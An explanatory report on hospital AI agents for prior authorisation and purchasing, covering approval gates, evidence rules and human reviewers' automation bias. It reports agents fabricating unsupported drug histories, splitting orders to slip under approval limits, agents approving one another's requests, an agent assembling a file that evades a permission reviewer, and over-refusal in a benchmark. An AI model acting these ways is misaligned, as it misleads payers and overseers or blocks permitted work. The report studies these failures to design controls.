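A false detail in the record can be harder to handle than a missing one, because the agent has no blank to notice. Omar, Sorin and colleagues put fabricated details into clinical cases in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025). According to Respan, a software vendor, the study used 300 cases and six models, with one false item per case, such as a fake test result or a condition that doesn't exist.

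Omar and colleagues found that the models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce these errors cut the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, but its rate only fell from 53% to 23%, which would still be far too high for letters to a payer. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference.

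These models are now old, but newer ones may not be much better. Respan says that in a 2026 follow-up, GPT-5 elaborated on the false detail in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. That figure is second-hand and should be treated with caution.

An agent that reads a copied-forward error is in much the same position as these models, except that it can look up the original test or prescription. None of these experiments gave the models a chart to search, so the results are better evidence of how models treat the information they are given than of how well an agent would look for what is missing. The agents in HealthAdminBench did have an EHR to search, but they rarely went back to it after discovering they needed another fact.

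### An arthritis request with a missing drug

Suppose the woman with rheumatoid arthritis took her second drug, hydroxychloroquine, at another clinic. Her hospital chart shows 18 months of methotrexate but doesn't mention the hydroxychloroquine. Her payer will cover abatacept only if two older drugs have failed after at least three months on each.

The agent might still claim that the second drug had failed. Hydroxychloroquine is a common choice for this disease and the policy requires two failures, so a model could easily write that she took it for six months without success. In her case this would be true, but the agent would have no evidence for it and might write the same about a patient who had never taken the drug. If the payer asked for the clinic note, the hospital would have nothing to send. If the payer approved the request without asking, the hospital would have obtained the approval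 with a claim it couldn't support, and might be liable.

If the agent instead leaves the drug out, every sentence in the letter is accurate, but the payer sees only one failed drug and refuses. To appeal, the hospital needs the record from the other clinic, which it could have requested at the start. The refusal might also persuade someone that the patient has tried only one drug. She could then spend another three months on a treatment that has already failed, while her joints get worse.

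The safer choice is to keep the draft and ask the rheumatology nurse which other arthritis drugs the patient has taken, when, at what dose and why she stopped. The question shouldn't name hydroxychloroquine, because a busy person might agree without checking. The patient remembers the drug, and the other clinic sends its note two days later. If the note confirms six months without improvement, the agent can cite it and finish the letter. If it shows that she stopped after five weeks because of a rash, she doesn't meet the criterion as written, a problem that guessing "six months" would have hidden. The rheumatologist can then decide whether to request an exception.

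Asking the other clinic might take 10 minutes of staff time and two days of waiting. If the clinic has closed or doesn't reply, the rheumatologist can record the patient's own account in a dated note. The letter should identify the account as the patient's so that the payer knows what kind of evidence it has, though the payer may not accept it.

### A glove order with a wrong count

The storeroom reorders gloves at 230 boxes because it expects to use 200 during the supplier's five-day lead time and wants 30 in reserve. Suppose wards have taken 60 boxes without scanning them. The agent follows the record correctly and drafts the requisition when the system shows 230 boxes, but the shelf holds only 170. At 40 boxes a day, those will last about four and a quarter days, so the hospital should expect to be 30 boxes short by the time the delivery arrives.

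The standard deviation of demand over five days is 8 × √5, or about 17.9 boxes. If $D$ is the demand before delivery and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that 170 boxes are enough is

$$P(D \le 170) = \Phi\left(\frac{170-200}{17.9}\right) \approx 0.05$$

The hospital set the reorder point to keep the chance of running out of gloves at 5%, but this error in the count raises it to 95%.

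A stock record can be incomplete even when no field is blank, so the agent needs other signs that something is missing. The last physical count may be months old, or a nurse may report that gloves are running low while the system shows plenty. Either is a good reason to ask someone to count the stock on the shelf.

The agent should submit the requisition for approval as usual and request a count the same day. It shouldn't wait for the result before ordering, because another 40 boxes leave the storeroom each day. If the count is 170, staff still have four days to borrow gloves or arrange a faster delivery of six cases, which would replace the missing 60 boxes. An earlier count would be even better, because someone who checked the shelf when the system showed 300 would find 240 and could correct the record before the order was due.

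The hospital could also keep 60 more boxes in reserve permanently. At $60 for a case of ten, that would tie up $360, which is reasonable for gloves. It makes less sense for products that are expensive or expire. In February 2025, the Gainesville hospital threw away 23 cartons of brain-activity sensors worth about $440 each, which VA OIG cites as an example of the risk of overstocking.

### Marking facts as unknown

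A checklist with only "met" and "not met" forces an agent to misreport gaps in the record. If a patient's chart doesn't show whether she tried a second arthritis drug, marking that requirement "met" makes an unsupported claim, while marking it "not met" treats the missing entry as proof that she never took the drug. Adding an "unknown" option avoids both mistakes.

Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese e-commerce company, works this out in detail for industrial purchasing. A buyer wants a replacement pump for a corrosive liquid, and the catalogue lists one with the right flow rate but no information about its seals. The pump is relevant, but nobody has shown that it will work. For each firm requirement $z$, Alibaba's rule is

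$$\text{status}(z)=\begin{cases}\text{violated} & \text{if valid evidence contradicts } z\\ \text{satisfied} & \text{if valid evidence supports } z \text{ and none contradicts it}\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Evidence is valid only if it comes from an approved source, applies to the product in question and is recent enough. If two sources conflict, the one with higher priority counts. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, the status is unknown. A product is eligible only if it meets every firm requirement. The software looks up or asks for missing facts, and if it can't get them, it declines to recommend the product. Preferences, such as a favourite brand, affect the ranking of eligible products but never exclude one.

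The same rule applies to the arthritis request. The patient meets the criteria for diagnosis and methotrexate treatment, but the criterion for the second drug is unknown. If her last negative tuberculosis test was 14 months ago, the tuberculosis criterion is also unknown, because the result is too old to support it but doesn't show that she has the disease. She needs a new test, which marking the criterion "not met" might not make clear.

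Alibaba presented the rule as a specification but did not test it from start to finish. Its model turned buyers' requests into structured requirements more accurately after the extra training, and a live trial increased sales, but neither result shows that the rule prevents bad purchases. Duke's authorisation tool, which prompts staff to stop if a patient doesn't meet every criterion, comes closer to a hospital test, though its results probably overstate how well it works.

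The rule also depends on the model assigning the right status to each criterion. It will not catch a criterion that the model wrongly marks as met, and faulty reasoning was the most common cause of failure in χ-Bench.

### Sources, blocks and who to ask

The agent should attach a dated source to every claim in the letter so that such mistakes are easier to catch. Ordinary software can check that each source exists, belongs to the right patient and is recent enough, and that doses and dates match the original entries. It is harder to check automatically whether a doctor's note shows that a drug failed, so a reviewer should read the cited passage.

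A link to a copied note could give false reassurance, because a note dated today may contain a statement from last year. Where possible, the agent should cite the original prescription, test result or examination. The Epic EHR that Grattan and colleagues studied records which characters in a note are typed, copied or filled in by a template. If a hospital gave its agent that information, the agent could trace copied text to an earlier entry or mark it as needing confirmation.

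Some facts shouldn't pass through a language model. The Taiwanese team first told its model not to introduce new values and had nurses check every note. The team still judged the risk too high, so it stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed them directly from the record. It kept the model for summarising written reports, where the model seemed more reliable. Awan and Raza propose a similar division for prior-authorisation letters.

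Ordinary software should also block submission while a required item is unknown. The results with the cautionary prompt suggest that an instruction to the model is a weaker safeguard. In urgent cases, a named member of staff should still be able to submit a request that states what is missing. The block should apply only where waiting is safer than acting, so an old stock count shouldn't hold up an order for gloves.

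Blocking a letter or requisition because information is missing is useful only if the agent's question reaches someone who can answer it. If a patient took a drug under another clinic's care, her rheumatologist can explain why she stopped it, but that clinic has the dates and doses. Registration staff can confirm her insurance. In purchasing, the storeroom can count stock, the supplier can confirm the lead time, and whoever maintains the item master can correct a pack size. The hospital should save each answer in the relevant record, with the date and the name of the person who gave it, so the agent doesn't have to ask again.

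### An agent that stops too often

All of this could lead an agent to ask so many questions that staff would rather do the work themselves. GPT-5.5's refusals to submit in χ-Bench show that this risk is real.

A rough calculation helps to show when stopping wipes out the saving. Suppose a letter takes 25 minutes to write by hand and 8 minutes to review if the agent has written it, which is within Awan and Raza's estimates. If the agent stops with only "insufficient information", someone might spend 5 minutes reading its work and 25 minutes writing the letter. When it stops on a share $s$ of requests, the average time in minutes is

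$$8(1-s) + 30s = 8 + 22s$$

This average reaches 25 minutes when the agent stops on about 77% of requests. If the agent instead keeps the draft and asks a precise question that takes 10 minutes to answer, the average is $8 + 10s$ minutes. Even an agent that asked about every request would then save an average of 7 minutes per request.

A clerk writing the letter by hand would also have to find the missing drug history, so the agent's questions add work mainly when they are unnecessary. To reduce unnecessary questions, the agent should search the medication record, scanned letters and any shared records before it asks anyone. It should also ask all its questions about a request at once, and only about items that the payer or the hospital requires.

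Before a hospital lets an agent submit anything, it can test the agent on old requests with complete records. It can remove an essential document from some of them and count how often the agent notices. It should also count how often the agent asks for something when nothing is missing.

How often an agent asks unnecessary questions can matter more than it seems to. Suppose an agent notices 95% of real gaps but also asks an unnecessary question on 40% of complete requests. If 100 of the next 1,000 requests have a gap, it will ask 95 useful questions and 360 unnecessary ones. Staff who find that four in five questions are unnecessary may start answering without looking. If the agent asked unnecessary questions on only 5% of complete requests, it would ask 45 of them, and about two-thirds of all its questions would be useful.

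## Where human approval should sit

Ordinary software can block a request with an obvious gap, but a request can look complete and still be wrong. Hospitals therefore also need approval gates, where the software stops the agent until a named person accepts or rejects the proposed action. A gate before every step would use up the time the agent saves. With too few gates, the agent could send a false claim to a payer, or a large order to a supplier, before anyone sees it.

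### Which actions need a gate

Five questions about an action settle most cases:

- **Can the hospital undo it?** Staff can delete a draft letter, but they can't recall a fax.
- **Does anything leave the hospital?** A payer keeps the records it receives, even if the hospital later withdraws the request.
- **What does it cost or commit the hospital to?** A purchase order creates a debt, and a weak appeal may use up one of the patient's chances.
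- **Does it assert a clinical fact?** A clerk can confirm that a patient took methotrexate for 18 months, but whether another drug would suit her is a medical judgement.
- **Could a fixed rule check it instead?** Software can compare a price with the contract on every order without getting tired.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software first block any action on a forbidden list, then allow any action on a safe list without approval, and send the rest to a person. An action that nobody anticipated therefore waits for approval, which is a sensible default for a hospital.

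General advice about agents can be too relaxed for hospital work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into those the agent takes freely, those it takes while notifying the user, and those that must wait for approval. It puts sending an email in the middle group, as something the user can recover from. That may be true of a meeting invitation, but an email with a patient's chart attached is hard to recall. A hospital should classify an action by what it sends and to whom, because the same tool can send both kinds of email.

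### The four-question test

Some rules are easy to write and hard to enforce at the moment the agent acts. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose four questions for deciding where a rule belongs:

1. **Observability:** can the software see the event before or as it happens?
2. **Decidability:** is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
3. **Timeliness:** can someone or something step in early enough to prevent the harm without defeating the task?
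4. **Attestability:** can the hospital reconstruct the facts afterwards from its records?

If $O$, $D$, $T$ and $A$ stand for "yes" answers to these questions, the test for a rule $r$ is

$$O(r) \land D(r) \land T(r) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{enforce } r \text{ before the action}$$

$$A(r) \land \neg\big(O(r) \land D(r) \land T(r)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{rely mainly on checking } r \text{ afterwards}$$

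A rule that purchase orders may go only to approved suppliers passes the first three questions, because the software can read the order, look up the supplier and stop the order before it is sent. A rule that a request for abatacept must include a tuberculosis result less than a year old also passes them.

If a surgeon has already used a hip implant, it is too late to check the requisition beforehand, so the hospital should check the price afterwards. Software cannot reliably decide whether a letter makes a fair case for the treatment, and Koch and Wellbrock leave such rules to human judgement. If software can neither detect an event nor reconstruct it later, the hospital has to prevent it when setting up the system, for example by never connecting the agent to payroll.

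Software can easily check whether an order is large enough to need approval, but it can't decide whether the hospital should buy the goods. The agent therefore stops automatically when an order needs approval, and a person decides whether to go ahead with the purchase.

Koch and Wellbrock describe three ways the controls on a hypothetical purchasing agent could fail. In the first, the agent reads an out-of-date supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a company that is no longer approved, because nothing checked the list just before the order went out. In the second, the agent waits for approval but doesn't record who gave it. In the third, a blanket ban on unlisted suppliers blocks a legitimate emergency purchase. A hospital that runs short of intravenous fluids could easily face this third problem, so its rules need an emergency route with a manager on call.

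The test is a way of organising decisions, and little evidence supports it yet. Koch and Wellbrock derived it from 24 sources and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that different people might place the same rule differently, and recommend measuring how often people agree.

### Who signs what

The table applies these tests to both tasks. "Alone" means the agent may act without approval, "waits" means it must stop for approval, and "never" means a person must do the work. The table is a reasoned starting point, and a hospital may have stricter local rules.

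| Action | Agent | Who signs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior authorisation** | | | |
| Read the chart and the payer's policy | Alone | Nobody | Changes nothing |
| Conclude that a treatment needs no approval | Waits, unless the payer's list is explicit | Authorisation specialist | The hospital may have to pay for the treatment |
| Draft the letter and choose attachments | Alone | Nobody | Staff can delete a draft |
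| Submit a request that only repeats signed notes and records | Waits | Authorisation specialist | Records leave the hospital |
| Submit a request that contains a new medical judgement | Waits | Clinician, then authorisation specialist | Asserts a clinical fact |
| Send further records to the payer | Waits | Authorisation specialist | Records leave the hospital |
| Answer the payer's medical question | Waits | Clinician | Asserts a clinical fact |
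| Conduct the doctor-to-doctor call | Never | Clinician conducts it | Needs a doctor's judgement |
| Copy the payer's decision into the EHR | Alone | Nobody | Software can compare it with the notice |
| Submit an appeal | Waits | Clinician and authorisation specialist | May use up a chance to appeal |
| Let an appeal deadline pass | Waits | Authorisation specialist, after asking the clinician | The patient may lose the treatment |
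| **Purchasing** | | | |
| Draft and submit a requisition | Alone | Nobody yet | An approver can still reject it |
| Order a contracted product within a pre-approved amount | Alone | Budget holder, in advance | Fixed rules can check it |
| Issue any other purchase order | Waits | Budget holder, and a buyer if it is outside the contract | Creates a debt |
| Substitute a product | Waits, unless clinicians have already approved the substitute | Clinician and buyer | May be unsuitable for patients |
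| Change or cancel an order already sent | Waits | Buyer | The supplier may charge for it |
| Record a delivery | Never | Whoever counted the goods | The agent can't see the pallet |
| Pay an invoice that doesn't match | Waits | Accounts-payable clerk, and a buyer if the price is wrong | Money leaves the hospital |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Never | Two finance employees | Invites fraud, and the money may be gone |

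Authorisation specialists sign more of these actions than clinicians do because most of a request is facts the hospital has already recorded. In the arthritis case, the specialist can check the rheumatologist's note to confirm that methotrexate failed. If the letter also includes a statement that a third older drug would be unsafe, and no note records this, the rheumatologist has to approve that statement. If a payer's form specifies who must sign it, the hospital has to follow that requirement.

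The table includes letting a deadline pass because an agent can do harm by doing nothing. In the χ-Bench test, unfinished work caused almost a quarter of failures. An approval step that only stops actions would not have caught these failures, so the software also needs to alert someone when a deadline is near.

Changes to a supplier's bank details need the strictest approval. A criminal can send an email that appears to come from the supplier and gives a new account number. The agent would treat this as a routine update, and every later payment would go to the criminal, even if the order, receipt and invoice all matched. One finance employee should phone the supplier on a number already in the hospital's records, not the number in the email, and a second should confirm the change. The agent can flag the email and prepare the form.

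### What makes an approval valid

Suppose the rheumatologist approves a letter at 10:00. At 10:05 the agent finds a newer clinic note, replaces one of the attachments with it and rewrites a sentence to match. If the software records only that she approved the request, it will submit a version of the letter she has never read.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, designed a system to prevent this. A separate program holds the login needed to submit, so the agent can't submit anything itself. Before it acts, the program checks four conditions, which translate to a hospital roughly as follows:

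- The request went through the right gate. An approval at the gate for ordinary requests doesn't cover an appeal.
- The same version of the hospital's rules applied throughout. If the rules change midway, the request needs a new check.
- The content is identical to what the reviewer approved.
- Any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic approval, meets conditions that the hospital set in advance.

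To meet the third condition, the software computes a hash, a short code derived from the whole file. Changing even one digit of a dose changes the hash, and the approval lapses. If the rheumatologist corrects the letter herself, the software stores her corrected version as the approved one. It also accepts each approval only once per transaction, which helps stop one signature from producing two orders.

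*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which the software stores a complete copy of the proposed action and executes that copy after approval. The agent can work on other requests while it waits, which matters in a hospital because a surgeon may not check the approval queue until the evening.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the software can reuse an earlier approval only if the relevant content matches, the rules are unchanged and the original reviewer's authority is still sufficient. It must also write a new record for the new request. A patient who has had abatacept for a year may need a renewal with nearly the same letter, but the agent normally couldn't reuse last year's approval, because a renewal needs a recent examination to show that the drug is working.

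Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on synthetic workflows and on 271,035 records from code review, translation and writing assistance. Their software rejected every type of faulty workflow they introduced, including those with a missing gate or the wrong kind. They didn't compare it with an approval system in daily use, and no part of the test involved a hospital. The design also assumes one decision-maker per gate, so a hospital would have to extend it for purchases that need two signatures.

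An approval that covers the exact content can still be a mistake. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) distinguishes whether an answer is right from whether the published answer is the one that passed the check. A hash can verify only the second. If the rheumatologist overlooks a wrong dose, the software will still submit it.

The approver also needs authority over the particular action, and the agent shouldn't take the requester's word for who has it. In an office purchasing example from *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned a short written policy into agent instructions that included asking the employee for the manager's name. A developer then had to add a step that looked up the manager in the personnel system, because an employee could otherwise name a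 friend.

A request should never count as approved because nobody replied. If the named approver is on leave, the request should go to a deputy the hospital appointed beforehand, and the record should show that the deputy signed.

### Spending limits and split orders

Hospitals usually tie approval to the amount, so a ward manager can sign for small purchases but a director must sign for large ones. An agent needs an exact limit, although staff can often cope with a vaguely worded one. Nakayama and colleagues use a policy under which expenses above $250 need a manager's approval, and point out that software needs a rule for a purchase of exactly $250. A hospital must also decide whether the amount includes tax and delivery, and whether the limit applies to each line or the whole order.

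An agent can get around even a precise limit by splitting an order. Suppose a director must approve anything over $5,000, and the storeroom wants 120 cases of gloves at $60 each, or $7,200. Three orders of 40 cases cost $2,400 each, so none needs the director's approval. If the agent is instructed to avoid delays, and small orders go through faster, splitting the order is an obvious way to comply, even without any intent to evade the limit.

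A reviewer who sees one order at a time can't detect this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent builds a file from the full invoice rows and then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

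One proposed approval prompt shows the reviewer the original instruction, the exact action and a plain statement of its combined effect, with links to the evidence. In an exploratory study with 80 volunteers, people approved 24% of unsafe requests with this prompt and 55% with a conventional one. Software can also catch some violations without a reviewer. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks what each file came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

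For split orders the software only needs to add. If $x_i$ is the value of each order for the same product and department in the past 30 days, and $x$ is the new order, the director should see it when

$$x + \sum_i x_i > 5{,}000$$

The third glove order would bring the total to $7,200, so it would be held for approval. Legitimate restocking would be held too, because the storeroom uses 40 cases every ten days and normally places three orders of $2,400 a month. From the third order onwards, every routine glove order would go to the director, and she would soon sign them without checking.

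It is better for the director to approve $7,200 of gloves a month in advance. Each order uses up part of that allowance, and any order that would exceed what is left goes to her. Splitting an order is then pointless, because three small orders use up as much of the allowance as one large one. The software should still add up orders across similar products and neighbouring departments, or the agent could buy a different glove once the allowance ran out.

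### One agent in several roles

Segregation of duties, which keeps any one person from controlling a whole purchase, began in accounting. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the US standards agency NIST includes the rule in its catalogue of security controls. Agents complicate the rule because a hospital may use one agent to help a nurse request gloves, a buyer place the order and a clerk process the invoice. If the agent uses a single account for all three tasks, the ERP can't identify which person it is working for.

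Dividing the work among several agents may solve very little. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites a warning that agents can approve their own requests by passing them to one another. A second agent is a useful extra check, particularly if it uses a different model, but two copies of one model may misread a delivery note in the same way, and neither is accountable for the money.

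The rule is simpler to apply to people. When an agent files a requisition for a nurse, the nurse is the requester, so she can't also approve it. When an agent starts an order from a stock count, nobody has asked for the items directly, so the requester should be whoever set the reorder point. The software can then check that the requester, approver, receiver and payer are different people before it releases any money. If a small hospital doesn't have four people available, someone outside the department should regularly review the department's purchases.

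Two systems from other fields show how software can enforce approval rules. The trading system in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) clears trades that follow a client's rules. If a user wants to override a rule, the system holds the trade until someone else with override authority approves it. *L3M* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can grant permissions to the agents beneath it but never to itself.

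Hospitals also have to separate the people who configure an agent from those who approve its work, as recommended in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from COSO, a body sponsored by US accounting and auditing associations. A purchasing manager who could raise the agent's limit from $5,000 to $50,000 and then approve its orders would have more control than the old paper system allowed. In one of COSO's examples, several people must approve a change to a threshold for automatic processing, and staff check a sample of the results afterwards.

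### Three positions on how much to sign

The most cautious view is that a person should sign every commit action. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) take this position on current medical agents in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*. The agent may prepare and queue an action, but a clinician must review it before it takes effect. They name prior authorisation as one of the uses. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar rule in a scientific computing system, where agents may edit files in a user's project freely but need confirmation for every job they submit.

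Others would have people sign only the exceptions. In COSO's example, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry by itself if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. All other entries go to a person. For a hospital, the confidence score is the weak point. In Afrasyab's experiments, models often answered confidently when essential information was missing, so it is safer to define exceptions by facts that software can check, such as a price that differs from the contract.

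A third group would let agents take pre-approved, low-risk steps and would check a sample later. Ye and colleagues expect medical agents to work increasingly this way once hospitals have explicit policies and precise access controls. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes four levels of human involvement, from reviewing every action to auditing after the fact. It calls constant oversight impractical at scale but still recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, which would include most submissions to a payer.

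GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) gives some support to checking before an agent acts, because it emphasises controls that prevent problems over those that find them later. It applies to US federal agencies, and so to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals.

These positions differ most over what justifies letting an action run without approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if users always approve a type of action, the hospital or company might consider letting it run automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues disagree. They would require any rule allowing this to state which cases it covers, what the software checks, which errors it can't catch and how to reverse a mistake. Their argument is stronger, because constant approval may mean that the agent is very good or that the reviewer has stopped reading the requests.

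### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to compare the three positions. Let $p$ be the chance that a request contains an error, $d$ the chance that a reviewer detects it, $L$ the average loss if nobody does, and $c$ the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, the hospital pays $c$ and still loses $p(1-d)L$ from errors the reviewer misses. The review is worthwhile when

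$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose 5% of requests contain an error, a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, each error costs $400 and each review costs $6. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × $400 = $12, twice its cost. If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, a review prevents an average loss of $4, which is less than its cost. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches 30% of errors. These values are illustrative, and the true detection rate is the hardest to guess.

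An error rate of 5% is optimistic for whole tasks. In the tests of healthcare office work, even the best agents failed about half of the tasks or more. If $p$ is 50%, a $6 review that catches only one error in five is worthwhile as long as the average error costs more than $60. Many of those failures were minor, such as an incomplete note in the EHR, but the result still favours having a person sign every submission for now.

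The case for having people sign only exceptions becomes stronger as agents improve. Suppose 1,000 requests have an overall error rate of 5%, and software can sort them into 700 routine ones with a 2% error rate and 300 exceptions with a 12% error rate.

| | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Errors caught | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | 1,000 | $6,000 | 30 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
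| Sign exceptions only | 300 | $1,800 | 21.6 | $8,640 | $6,840 |

Signing only the exceptions has a net advantage of $840 over reviewing everything, although it lets through eight more errors. The advantage would be much larger if reviewing everything made people careless. If doing 1,000 reviews reduced the detection rate to 20%, reviewers would catch only 10 errors, fewer than half as many as they would by reviewing only the exceptions.

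The hospital could also sample 10% of the routine requests after submission, at a cost of $420. This would be too late to prevent errors in those requests, and it can be slow to reveal a rise in the error rate. If the rate rose from 2% to 5%, a sample of 70 would still contain no errors about 12% of the time.

The rule compares reviewing the agent's letters with not reviewing them, but the hospital could also have clerks write them by hand. At $45 an hour, an 8-minute review costs $6 and a letter that takes 25 minutes by hand costs $18.75. If clerks make a $400 error in 1% of their letters, the average cost by hand rises to $22.75. Including errors, a letter from the agent costs $14 with a reviewer who catches 60% of them, $20 with no reviewer and $22 with a reviewer who catches 20%. Most of the saving therefore depends on good review, and a hospital whose reviewers miss most errors should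 try to improve review before considering dropping it.

The cost of a review also depends on who does it. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, an 8-minute review costs about $27, more than the $12 it saves. If the authorisation specialist checks the rest of the letter, the doctor can read only the one or two sentences that need medical judgement, which might take a minute and cost about $3.

The rule doesn't count the legitimate requests that reviewers wrongly reject. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers with the conventional prompt rejected about 8% of legitimate requests. If each wrong rejection cost $30 in extra work, these rejections would add more than $2 to the average cost of a review. The hospital should also do the calculation separately for each type of action, because an average loss can hide a rare disaster, such as a payment to a criminal's account, which could cost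 more than hundreds of badly written letters.

The most serious omission is harm to patients from delay. A review can save time by preventing a denial, but it makes every patient wait, including those whose requests were correct. Suppose each undetected error leads to a denial that delays treatment by 14 days. With the original values, the review saves an average of

$$0.05 \times 0.6 \times 14 = 0.42 \text{ days}$$

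or about ten hours per request. If requests wait in the reviewer's queue for longer than that, the gate delays treatment on average, even though it saves the hospital money. Putting a price on the delay would let the hospital add it to $c$, but a day's wait means something different for a patient with cancer than for one with a stiff knee. It is more practical to set a time limit for each queue, put urgent requests first and have a second reviewer on duty when the first is busy.

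## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

An approval step is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches enough errors, and in the experiments closest to this setting, people missed most of them. Doctors overlooked two-thirds of the faulty drafts in one study, and software testers approved 86% of dangerous commands in another. The experiments used patient messages, diagnoses and computer commands, not prior-authorisation letters or purchase requisitions, so they are only a rough guide to how many errors an authorisation specialist or a budget holder would catch.

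### Why a signature is not a check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute it to limited attention. People can't examine everything closely, so they pay less attention to a system that is usually right. If that is correct, even conscientious and expert reviewers will miss errors.

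A clerk who writes the arthritis letter has to look up each fact in the chart, and may come across the note about a rash. A reviewer who sees only the draft can judge whether it is clear and consistent, but can't tell whether the patient took hydroxychloroquine for six months or five weeks. Omissions are especially hard to notice because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare.

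Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so reviewers can't rely on clumsy prose to spot errors. This plausibly makes people less careful, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the studies it covers didn't test the idea directly.

Many approvers are also doing other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who must pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. A ward manager who approves requisitions between other duties is in much the same position. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, time pressure was one factor that affected how closely people oversaw their agents.

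### Experiments with planted errors

The experiment most like letter review is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit any draft before "sending" it. On average they missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

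Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, so one unusually difficult case doesn't explain the result. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

An authorisation specialist might do better, because a payer's list of criteria gives them something definite to check. But 22% of the drafts in the simulation contained errors, and people may be less alert when errors are rarer. The sample was also small and came from one hospital system.

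*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six fictional cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect their scores on the other three cases, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors.

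All 44 participants in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They didn't have to use the AI's advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but a hospital shouldn't rely on training alone. Diagnosing a patient is harder than comparing a letter with a chart, so the effect may differ in size when reviewers check letters.

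*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

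The order in which the correct and incorrect results appeared is more relevant here than the task, because reviewers of a good agent would also see a run of correct work before the first serious mistake. Reading an X-ray has little in common with checking an order for gloves.

### How often people approve without changes

Companies that make coding agents have better data on approvals than hospitals do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its coding agent's requests for permission to act. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will also approve 97% of requests if 5% of them contain an error.

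Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers blocked it. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the commands.

The company published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with that automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a budget holder who is responsible for real money may read more carefully. Even so, the drop during longer sessions should worry a hospital that plans to give one person a long queue.

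Yan's preprint *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is closer to requisitions because it included purchases. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones, or 32% excluding a fairly harmless phone call to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. About a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass that wasn't part of the task.

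Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the actions they hadn't requested. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test that explanation. Yan recruited some of this group separately, after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. None of the participants was spending real money or had a budget to protect.

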